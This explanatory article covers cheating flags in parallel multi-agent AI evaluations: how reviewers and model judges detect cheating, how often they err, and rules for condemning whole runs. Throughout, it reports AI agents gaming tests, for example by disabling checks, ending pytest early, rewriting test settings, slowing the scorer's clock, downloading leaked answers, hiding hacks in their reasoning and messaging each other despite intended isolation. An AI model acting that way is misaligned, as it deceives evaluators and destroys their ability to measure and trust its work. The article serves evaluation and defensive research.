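# Cheating flags and collective accountability in parallel multi-agent runs

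## Parallel runs, graders and cheating flags

A grader puts a cheating flag on an AI agent's work when the agent seems to have passed a test, or tried to, by forbidden means. Evaluators now launch tens to thousands of agents at once, often on the same tasks. If those agents can read one another's messages, files or answers, a flag on one raises doubts about the rest, because their answers may derive from the same cheat. The overall score may also no longer measure what the evaluators intended. Somebody then has to decide which results to keep, and whether the consequences fall on the flagged agent alone or on every agent launched with it.

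### Agents, attempts and runs

An agent is one running copy of a language model with its own context (the text it has in view), tools and record of actions. A model alone only produces text. Surrounding software lets it run commands or open files, feeds the results back, and repeats the cycle until the agent submits something or runs out of time. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that an agent determines for itself how to accomplish its task. This freedom makes cheating possible, because an agent given a goal but no set method will sometimes use a method nobody wanted.

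An attempt is one agent's try at one task, from first prompt to final submission. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this a "trial" and recommends several per task, because the same model behaves differently from one try to the next. A run is all the attempts that an evaluator launches together under one setup, though many evaluators use "run" for a single attempt.

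The transcript of an attempt records the agent's actions, the outputs of its tools and, if the evaluator keeps it, the agent's reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent that books flights may write that the booking went through, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Cheating often shows only in the transcript, because a copied answer and an honestly derived one can leave identical outcomes.

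A grader scores the submission, and it can be a program, a model or a person. Programs are fast and consistent, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human graders are slow and expensive, but they remain the standard for judging the other two. An evaluation can use all three on one attempt, for example with a program checking the answer and a model reading the transcript.

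### Cheating flags and capture strings

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that spoils the measurement. Examples include looking up the solution and fooling the scorer. The definition does not depend on the agent's state of mind. The *Background* to that work from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, treats cheating as a violation of the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was doing anything wrong. A flag in this sense means only that a result is unsound, though people easily read it as a finding of guilt.

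CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how flags are produced in practice. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had three reviewer models read each one, along with a list of known cheats for that benchmark and details of the intended solution. Each reviewer returns the categories of cheating it found, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool combines the scores, and CAISI reported the detections with an average confidence of at least 5. A reviewer can also add a separate "unintended solution" mark if the cheat led directly to a pass. This second mark is useful because an attempt to cheat can deserve a flag even if it failed.

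In hacking tasks, the agent must break into a system and bring back a piece of secret text as proof. Security people call this text a "flag", but here it is called a "capture string" to distinguish it from a cheating flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities in which every target holds a freshly generated string outside the agent's authorised reach. Submitting the right string shows that the agent ran unauthorised code, but not how it managed to do so. Wang and colleagues therefore treat capture as necessary but not sufficient, and have a second agent read the transcript to judge whether the first one used the intended vulnerability or some easier shortcut. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a later benchmark of the same family, also uses secret strings, and its evaluators run a manual audit to reject any that an agent took directly from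 the test environment. An agent can therefore submit the correct capture string and still receive a cheating flag for the way it obtained it.

### Independent and coordinated runs

Agents in an independent run don't see anything the others have done. In a coordinated run, or swarm, they can read or build on one another's work, with or without permission.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) directly compares coordinated and independent agents searching for security vulnerabilities in open-source software, in a test from August of that year. In the coordinated version, Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt covering 15 projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each submission was new and valid. In the independent version,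 Anthropic assigned separate agents to different sections of code, and they worked alone.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities over 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million. That is roughly ten per million tokens for the swarm and three for the independent agents, but the two groups searched different code. The independent agents were told to look in each project's core directories, while the swarm could search anywhere and made about half of its finds outside those directories. Counting only the core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on that basis. Anderson reads the result the same way in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Because the independent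 agents made only 21 finds, the remaining gap is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

The swarm found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the agents working alone had found, despite using four times as many tokens. The agents in the swarm built themselves tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug, and they seem to have searched differently because they were working together.

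This is a mild case of coordination. As Anthropic points out, these agents did not directly rely on one another's work, and a bug that one missed did not harm the next. Even so, several agents already shared credit for a find, because one had submitted it, others had reviewed it, and the arbiter had let it through. If a submission had turned out to be fabricated, it would not have been obvious how far the fault extended beyond the agent that submitted it.

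Parallel runs are not always as independent as evaluators intend. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents in 122 separate attempts at simulated hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that, in OpenAI's tests on ExploitGym the same month, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages.

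Agents can also behave alike without any contact. When Anthropic started 30 agents simultaneously on a game-building project, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Copies of one model tend to do similar things in similar situations, so two agents that cheat in the same way may have shared the method or come up with it independently.

### Scoring many attempts

Suppose ten agents try one task independently and three pass. The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which here is 30%.

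Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Make n attempts, count the c that pass, and work out how often a random group of k would contain no pass at all:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For a whole benchmark, one averages this over the tasks. In the example there are 120 ways to pick three attempts out of ten, and 35 of them contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 85 in 120, or about 71%. (Raising the failure rate to the third power instead gives 66%; Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.)

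Best-of-n is both a procedure and a score. The system produces n answers, a selector rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. The score depends on how well the selector chooses. If it picks a passing answer in 51 of the 85 groups that contain one, best-of-3 is 51 out of 120, or 42.5%. Choosing at random would bring the score back to 30%. Best-of-3 cannot exceed pass@3, because the selector cannot pick a correct answer that no run produced. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses this ceiling when comparing models.

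The gap between the measures can be wide. Chen and colleagues tested a model on 164 programming problems, and it solved 37.7% with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Selecting one of the 100 by the probability the model assigned to it, without running the tests, gave a correct answer for only 44.5%.

More attempts can even make best-of-n worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that only the single highest rating counts. Let correct answers get ratings with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, both bell-shaped. If correct answers rate higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a small sample favours the correct answers. In a large enough sample some wrong answer gets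 a freakishly high rating and wins. Write $d = \mu_c - \mu_w$ for the gap between the means and $s = \sigma_w - \sigma_c$ for the gap between the standard deviations. The best wrong rating catches up with the best correct one at around

$$n^\star = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

With $d = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, that is $e^2$, or about seven attempts. The wrong answer with an unusually high rating could easily be one built to please the grader.

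The three measures also capture different things, and the International Network asks evaluators to document which one they used. As ordinarily read, all three assume that the attempts are independent, an assumption Yano and colleagues state explicitly. If one of the three successful agents in the example posts its answer and the other nine copy it, all ten pass, and the measured pass@1 rises from 30% to 100% although the model has become no better at the task.

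### One leaked answer, three agents

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, work on the same problem and can all write to a shared folder. A finds the answer in a file that the evaluators left behind by mistake, submits it, and saves it in a note in the folder. B reads the note and submits the same answer. C never looks in the folder and solves the problem correctly on its own. The grader reads the three transcripts one at a time. It flags A for using the leaked file, but passes B along with C because B's transcript shows only an agent reading what looks like an ordinary note.

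A is the simple case if the flag is right, because its pass is then no evidence that the model can solve the problem. B was exposed, meaning that it saw another agent's cheat or something derived from it. It may have copied the answer, checked nearly finished work against it, or read it and carried on without using it. It may have been unable to tell where the note came from. Under NIST's standard, that ignorance would not make its pass valid, since the evaluators wanted to know whether the model could find the answer and B's pass cannot show that. Whether B should be penalized is a separate, harder question.

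C appears not to have cheated, but the evidence is only that its transcript doesn't show it seeing the folder's contents, so this conclusion is only as reliable as the record. If the contents could have reached C by an unlogged path, such as a shared tool, we can say only that C is not known to have seen them. The matching answers aren't evidence either way, because correct answers always match.

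The grader first counts three passes out of three. Failing A reduces the count to two, and failing B as well reduces it to one. Voiding the whole run would also discard C's result, the only good evidence in the run, because of a breach in which C had no part. Anderson observes that a group need not have the properties of its members. The same can be true of scores, since C's pass can be sound while the run's pass rate is not.

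Under pass@3, C's honest pass is enough to count the task as solved, so the problem doesn't seem to affect the result here. If C had worked just as honestly but failed, the result would depend on whether B's pass, which no grader has flagged, should count, because A's has been disqualified.

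## How a grader decides that an agent cheated

### Solution contamination and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two classes. In solution contamination, an agent accesses information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring and gets a high score for work that doesn't do what the task intended. A contaminated answer can be correct, but gamed work usually has a defect that a better test would reveal.

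CAISI found both kinds when it searched its old transcripts of models from 2024 and 2025. In one case of contamination, on a set of hacking-competition tasks called Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a capture string, and submitted what it found. In another, on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair old bugs in open-source software, OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

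The grader gaming was cruder. In one SWE-bench task, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but it disabled the check instead. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to attack a server through one particular vulnerability, but the scorer only tests for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. GPT-4o passed by flooding the server with random data.

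Hamin and Edelman give the share of transcripts in which cheating led to a pass:

| Benchmark | Class | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds. People checked every successful cheat that CAISI's review tool found, which should remove most false flags, but they never saw the cheats that the tool missed. The table also leaves out failed cheating, which was far more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench guessed at the capture string on at least one of the 40 tasks, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

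The counts are also small. The SWE-bench figures come from two passes by o3 and five by o4-mini, out of 498 tasks that five models each tried once. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has 15 tasks, and several had a loophole that more than one model found, so the 4.8% probably reflects those tasks more than any general readiness to cheat.

### Two evaluators for the same code

Grader gaming in code is relatively easy to test for, because an evaluator can run the same submission under two sets of conditions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Python programs in its experiments on how hacks pass between agents.

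Hu and colleagues call their default evaluator leaky. It uses pytest, a common testing tool that runs the agent's code and also loads settings files that the agent supplies. An agent can exploit this in three known ways: it can end the test process with a success signal before pytest records any failure, return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects, or supply a settings file that reports failed tests as passed. Their strict evaluator prevents all three by running the program in a separate process without pytest, calling the function directly and comparing the output with the expected answer as text.

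They count a submission $s$ as a confirmed hack only if it meets three conditions at once:

$$D(s) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0$$

Here $D(s)$ is the set of known tricks that a scan of the code finds, and the two $E$ terms are the evaluators' verdicts, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Some possible submissions show why the criterion needs all three:

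| Submission | Trick found | Leaky | Strict | Confirmed hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | No | Pass | Pass | No |
| Correct program with an exit command that never runs | Yes | Pass | Pass | No |
| Honest program that the strict evaluator rejects for an unrelated reason | No | Pass | Fail | No |
| Wrong program that ends the tests early | Yes | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Program with the test answers written into it | No | Pass | Pass | No |

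A scan alone would flag the correct program with the unused exit command. A pass from the leaky evaluator is not useful by itself because all five programs pass. Disagreement between the evaluators is better evidence because it shows that the program succeeds only under pytest, but it would also flag the honest program that the strict evaluator happened to reject. Combining the conditions makes such mistakes less likely, but an honest program could still contain an unused trick and fail the strict evaluator for some other reason.

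The criterion misses the cheat in the last row. The strict evaluator uses the same test inputs as the leaky one, so a program that has memorised the expected answers passes both. Two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained sometimes passed the strict evaluator, and most of those passes came from hard-coded answers.

The criterion seems very reliable when it confirms a hack. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 randomly chosen confirmed hacks by hand, half using the early exit and half the settings file, and upheld all 400. Because the sample included only confirmed hacks, this check can't measure how many hacks went unflagged.

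Reading the agents' reasoning would have been a poor substitute for testing their code, because the reasoning hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in nearly all confirmed hacks by the Llama and Gemma models and in about 30% of those by the two Qwen models.

### Checks on the result and checks on the path

The strict evaluator is a result check, which examines only what the agent submitted. A path check examines how the agent produced that submission, for example which files it opened and which sites it visited.

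To detect contamination, a grader often has to check how an agent got its answer. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records belonging to the same customer. One agent built a matching program from the data it had received. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both passed with the same score, and a grader could not have told them apart by comparing their output with the correct answers.

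Result checks also fail if the submission can alter the check. In another of their examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which software verifies each proof. The agent's file changed a setting to switch off part of that verification. The evaluator rebuilt the project with the changed setting and gave full marks to an invalid proof.

Path checks have the opposite weakness, because they can flag a forbidden step that didn't produce the result. In CAISI's SWE-bench transcripts, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes to the software it was repairing, but never at the fix for the bug. The agent in the Lean task had earlier tried to edit some stored build files and given up, and the attempt didn't contribute to its pass. An evaluator who wants to know how agents behave would flag such steps, but one who only wants a sound score might not.

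Agent B in the shared-folder example could pass both kinds of check, because its answer is correct and a log of opened files shows only that it read a note.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) combines the two kinds of check. Its agents train machine-learning models and can edit the script that computes their score. The evaluation software records whether that script has changed and whether the training code opened the test data. It also compares the reported score with one computed from a clean copy of the script. If the scores differ but the software finds no tampering or leakage, the paper labels the case inconclusive.

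This caution prevented some false flags. In the setting without protections, the scores differed in 11 of 240 control episodes although the control agent had done nothing wrong, so flagging every mismatch would have meant a false flag rate of nearly 5%. Because they also required path evidence, Atinafu and Cohen had no false flags in their 960 control episodes. The test was easy, however, because the control agent made no edits. Their definition counts any change to the scoring script as attempted tampering, so an honest agent that tidied the script could still be flagged.

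An evaluator can make path checks more certain by planting the shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds hidden solutions and readable test files to 89 command-line tasks, so that software can detect directly whether an agent uses them. This method detects only the planted shortcuts.

Zheng and colleagues tried to cover more ground. Their system collects records from the evaluation's own machinery, such as which files reached the scorer and where the score came from, and passes selected evidence to several model judges. It keeps a loophole in the task separate from an agent's use of it, and it can return "inconclusive". They tried it on 144 runs whose correct verdict they already knew:

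| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no loophole in the task | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, loophole in the task | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known cheat | 50 | 2 | 8 |

Zheng and colleagues report 96% accuracy, excluding 18 inconclusive cases. Accuracy falls to 84% if those cases count as failures. All three false flags were against honest agents whose tasks had a loophole.

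A model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time on the same classes of run, worse than a coin toss. Zheng and colleagues had picked hard tasks that nobody could settle by inspecting the task alone. The result still shows how much a transcript can leave out, since it may not record what the scorer read.

### Degrees of suspicion

Many graders give a score instead of a yes or no. In *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model judge read the transcript and test output of each attempt at one of 20 long software tasks and rated how suspicious the attempt was from 0 to 1. Honest work scores near 0. A score of about 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as opening a solution file or probing the tests, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass.

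*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for agents that repair faults in running software systems. It counts a score of at least 0.3 as an attempt to cheat and a score of at least 0.85 as an exploit. An exploit is successful if the agent also passed the task. The score measures how serious the conduct was, not the probability that the agent cheated. A judge could be certain that an agent opened a solution file and still score the conduct 0.3.

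Moving the threshold therefore changes what the evaluator is counting. Of the 1,300 attempts in SWE-Marathon, 13.8% scored at least 0.3 and 10.2% scored at least 0.85, but none of the agents that submitted a bypass passed. An evaluator could report any of these three figures as the rate of cheating. The 13.8% describes what agents tried, while the zero is relevant to whether the pass rate is sound. The zero covers only the bypasses that the audit identified, and Desai and colleagues did not measure how many it missed.

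The choice of judge can matter as much as the threshold. Fu and colleagues had four models judge the same 2,272 attempts:

| Judge | Scored 0.3 or more | Scored 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.85 cuts the number of flagged attempts from about 1,550 to about 70. Keeping the threshold at 0.3 and switching the judge to Claude Opus 5 cuts it to about 340.

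The judges agreed more on how to rank the attempts than on how to categorize them. Fu and colleagues measured agreement on categories with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.204 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.854. The two models mostly agreed on which attempts looked worse, but GPT-6 Astra gave higher scores. Fu and colleagues don't claim that any of the four judges was more accurate than the others.

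A threshold chosen for one judge may be badly wrong for another. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each judge in each environment, so that the judge flags 5% of honest examples. This makes judges comparable, but it requires examples known to be honest, and the 5% rate may not hold on other kinds of task.

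Missing scores are another complication. Fu and colleagues began with 3,000 attempts and lost more than 700 from the comparison, almost all because a judge refused to read the transcript. Claude Opus 5.5 alone refused 696. An attempt that no judge has read has no flag, so readers could easily mistake it for a clean one.

### How often model judges err

A judge can flag an honest attempt or miss a cheat, and reducing one error usually increases the other. METR measured both with MALT, a collection of agent transcripts labelled for cheating and related behaviour. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts, METR's best judge caught 87% of the reward hacking. METR chose 5% because its staff could check roughly that many false flags by hand during an evaluation.

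Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating. The judge catches about 9 of them and wrongly flags about 50 honest ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. If 100 of the 1,000 involve cheating, it catches 87 and wrongly flags 45, so about two thirds of its flags are right. When cheating is as rare as CAISI found on most of its benchmarks, a single flag from such a judge justifies little more than reading the transcript.

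A judge can miss cheating that is in plain view. In one MALT transcript, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead altered the clock the scorer used, so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly, and included a comment explaining the change. The judge, o4-mini, gave a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR also found that its judges rarely used the middle of their 0–10 scale, so moving the threshold within that range changes few verdicts.

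Graders' accuracy varies widely with the material. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 made one false flag and no known misses on programming-contest problems with clear requirements. Those problems are short, and the paper predicts that larger code bases will be harder. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a more difficult test of 517 synthetic transcripts, 249 of them honest. The best model scored 45% on a measure that penalises both misses and false flags. Models had particular trouble with hacks that they could recognise only by understanding the code's purpose.

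The same model reached 63% when it compared several transcripts. This is encouraging for parallel runs, which produce many transcripts of the same task. But the comparison worked better when more of the group was honest, so it may help least when many agents have cheated.

Human checks of flagged transcripts can make a judge look better than it is. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told agents to look for shortcuts, and a judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing transcripts as hacks. The researchers then checked the first 49 task environments with a confirmed hack and found no false flags. But if three quarters of the transcripts are hacks, even a careless judge's flags will mostly be right, and checking only flagged transcripts can't reveal hacks the judge missed.

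Two judges can make the same mistake, and a second opinion doesn't catch it when they do. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a set of 25 deliberately difficult cases, each matched the human label in 19. They agreed with each other on 23 of the cases, but in 5 of those their shared verdict contradicted the human label.

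Some false flags come from unclear rules, and evaluators can fix these without a better judge. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, to avoid missing whole types of cheating, and then refining their instructions by hand. CAISI's reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking tasks until they received a description of the intended solution. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt also told agents not to look up any further details of the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. False flags fell after CAISI rewrote its prompts to state what was allowed.

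Studies differ on how much judges depend on seeing the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning from transcripts of hacked command-line tasks, and the judge's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The AUC is the chance that the judge rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest attempt. METR saw little difference for reward hacking, probably because the cheat usually appears in the code anyway, but it had few suitable transcripts to compare. If judges do rely on the reasoning, they will be worse at detecting cheating from transcripts when models solve tasks without writing their reasoning down.

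## How one agent's flag becomes a verdict on the run

A cheating flag initially marks one attempt. It can become a verdict on the whole run if the other agents' results depend on the flagged work, or if the evaluator has a rule for condemning all the agents together. Because graders make mistakes, the number of flags this rule requires matters as much as how the agents are connected.

### Routes from one agent to the others

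One agent's flag applies most directly to the whole run when the team shares a final answer. In the multi-agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, teams of 5 or 10 agents worked on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. The agents could message one another, and a lead agent submitted the team's answer. Such a team gets one score per problem, so if a member finds a leaked answer and the lead submits it, the other members have no separate results that could be scored instead.

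A cheat doesn't always reach the final answer, though. Hu and colleagues had four coding agents solve the same task separately, one of which had learned to hack during training. A fifth agent saw their anonymised files and whether each had passed the leaky evaluator, then wrote the team's submission. On tasks where the hack had passed, almost none of the final submissions were hacks if at least one honest coder had also passed. If none had, the hack still reached the final submission with several of the models they tried as the fifth agent. A flag on one team member is therefore more worrying on a task that no other member has solved.

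Agents can also pick up a cheat from a shared workspace or code library, as B did when it read A's note. A leaked answer spoils only results on the same task, but a leaked method can spoil results on other tasks too. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, two agents recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory after each task, and some models adopted the hack on later tasks, even though the memory held no answers to them. According to METR, the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its capture strings, a still more general method that gave them the string for any of their tasks.

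A coordinator that doesn't cheat can still spread the effects of a subagent's cheating. In the multi-agent BrowseComp test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the coordinator could only start subagents, so everything it learned from the web came through them. If one subagent had found a leaked answer, the coordinator might have relied on it in later instructions to the others.

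Hu and colleagues had a coordinator assign each task to one of four coders after looking at the coders' earlier programs and pass records. Several of the models tested as coordinator chose the hacking coder more often than they chose a clean version of the same model in its place, presumably because hacking had improved its record. The hacking thus changed which agent did the work, even if no other agent saw it.

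AISI's agents reused one another's GitHub accounts, so an account name in a log no longer identified one agent. On a leaderboard, all the attempts in a submission appear under one name and usually run in the same harness, the software around the model, so a cheat built into the harness could affect any of them. Harbor, a framework for agent evaluations, has a test set for judges that detect cheating. The set separates cheating by the harness (469 of its 1,000 attempts) from reward hacking on the task (373).

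### What published rules do

An evaluator could also adopt an explicit rule that disqualifies every agent in a run if one of them cheats, even if the agents had no contact. No published system card, benchmark rules or leaderboard policy appears to include such a rule, and there appears to be no published case of one agent's flag voiding a whole run.

The closest example is the policy of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with a public leaderboard. A model judge reads every passing attempt in a submission. If it finds that the agent exploited a loophole, such as by finding the solution online, that attempt scores 0 and the others keep their scores. Submitters can challenge the finding. If the submitters themselves altered the benchmark to help their agent, or gave it information about specific tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission.

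The maintainers have applied both parts of the policy. ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several attempts it downloaded the solution and put it in this file. The maintainers changed the scores of those attempts to 0. They removed two other entries entirely. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions in the program for its agent, OB-1. QuantFlow had uploaded each task's tests when setting up its agent, Pilot, and said the upload was an accident. Material built into an agent or its setup could have affected any attempt, so removing every attempt is easier to justify in these cases than it would be because of one agent's search.

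A whole run can also be invalid without any agent having cheated. In an earlier submission, OpenBlock gave OB-1 a fixed 30 minutes per task, which was more than the rules allowed on 75 tasks and less on 3. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith, but they replaced the score with a footnote because it was not comparable with the others. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 returned to first place the day after the notice.

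Anthropic handles flags problem by problem. After the team tests of Opus 5, a verifier model and an automated pipeline searched for leaked answers, and any problem they flagged counted as incorrect. With Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 problems in a multi-agent run that Anthropic had already reported. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

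Even the agents in the ExploitGym tests seem to have expected consequences only for individual attempts. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its capture string illegitimately, because they thought a grader would read its transcript and disqualify it. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check.

Evaluators may follow harsher unpublished rules than these policies. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported, beside the headline score, how many attempts failed, errored or were skipped. If an evaluator discarded a run over a single flag, there could easily be no public record of it.

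### Rules for combining flags

If an evaluator wants a single verdict on the run, the simplest rule is to condemn the run if any agent is flagged. This is reasonable if the flag is certainly right and every result depends on the flagged work, as when a team submits one answer. Otherwise, the rule can discard sound results, such as C's in the shared-folder example, or condemn an honest run because of one grader mistake.

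The risk grows quickly with the number of agents. Let $a$ be the grader's false flag rate, and suppose that all $n$ agents are honest. Each one escapes a flag with probability $1-a$. If the grader's mistakes are independent, all of them escape with probability $(1-a)^n$, so the chance of a false verdict is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With a false flag rate of 1%, the any-flag rule misclassifies 9.6% of honest runs as cheating when there are 10 agents and 63.4% when there are 100. With 1,200 agents, about the number that exchanged messages in the ExploitGym tests, it misclassifies over 99.99%. At the 5% false flag rate of METR's best judge, the rule would misclassify 40% of honest runs with 10 agents and 99.4% with 100.

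To keep the chance of a false verdict at some level $q$, the evaluator needs a false flag rate of

$$a = 1-(1-q)^{1/n}$$

If false flags are independent, keeping the chance of at least one in a run of 100 honest agents to 5% requires a false-flag rate of about 0.051% per agent, or one in roughly 1,950 honest attempts. An evaluator who started with METR's judge could reach that rate only if human reviewers threw out about 99% of the judge's false flags.

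Anthropic applied an any-flag rule on a small scale in its team tests, where a leak found by any member could make the problem count as incorrect. The 10-agent team scored 93.6%, so the check can't have flagged more than 6.4% of the problems. If it had examined each agent separately, with independent errors and a false flag rate of 1%, it would have wrongly flagged 9.6% of the problems where no agent cheated. The check therefore either had a lower false flag rate or didn't examine each agent separately.

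An evaluator can reduce false verdicts by requiring at least $k$ flags. With independent errors, the chance that an honest run reaches the threshold is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}a^j(1-a)^{n-j}$$

At a false flag rate of 1%, a threshold of five flags condemns only about 0.3% of honest 100-agent runs. But the rule can miss a single cheat with wide effects. It works only if cheating involves at least $k$ agents and the grader flags at least $k$ of them. If A had shared its leaked answer with 99 agents and all of them had submitted it, the run could contain 100 worthless passes and one flag.

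A fixed threshold also becomes useless as the run grows. On average, 1,200 honest agents would collect 12 false flags, and 99.3% of such runs would have at least five. The evaluator can instead condemn the run when flags reach a set share of the agents. The table gives the chance of a false verdict under each rule, again with independent errors and a false flag rate of 1%:

| Rule | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,200 agents |
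|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.99% |
| At least five flags | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| At least 5% of agents | 9.6% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |

With 10 agents, a single flag is enough to reach a 5% share, so the share rule gives no more protection than the any-flag rule. With 1,200 agents, the share rule almost never leads to a cheating verdict against an honest run, but 59 agents could cheat and be flagged without triggering it.

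The result also depends on which agents the evaluator counts. Only a small minority of the agents in the ExploitGym tests exchanged messages, no more than 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. A rule with a 20% threshold would have cleared the whole run even if a grader had flagged every agent that exchanged messages.

SWE-bench (2025) describes a share rule in use. The maintainers of the bug-fixing benchmark measured how often each submission's patches contained the reference solution word for word. On SWE-bench Verified, the average was 6.7% and the highest was 13%, leaving out one outlier. They decided that a rate above 20% would lead only to a request for clarification. One exact match is weak evidence of cheating, since a short fix may have only one obvious form. A share rule can still be useful, because a rate far above every other submission's is much harder to explain by chance.

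Another approach is to count only flags on work that reached the final answer. If five of 100 agents contributed and the false flag rate is 1%, the chance of a false verdict is 4.9%, because only those five can trigger one. This rule requires a complete record of who contributed what. An agent may have influenced the answer by ruling out a dead end or suggesting a method, and the final text won't show it. In the aggregation experiment by Hu and colleagues, the fifth agent wrote its own program from anonymised files, so a close reading of the result might not reveal whose work it had used. The rule also ignores failed attempts to cheat, which matter to an evaluator who wants to know how the agents behave.

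None of these rules shows whether the agents worked together, so an evaluator may want a separate test for coordination. The best evidence is a record of contact, such as messages or files that one agent wrote and another opened. A test based on these records will miss any channel the evaluator didn't log. If the run allows contact, the test must also distinguish permitted cooperation from shared cheating.

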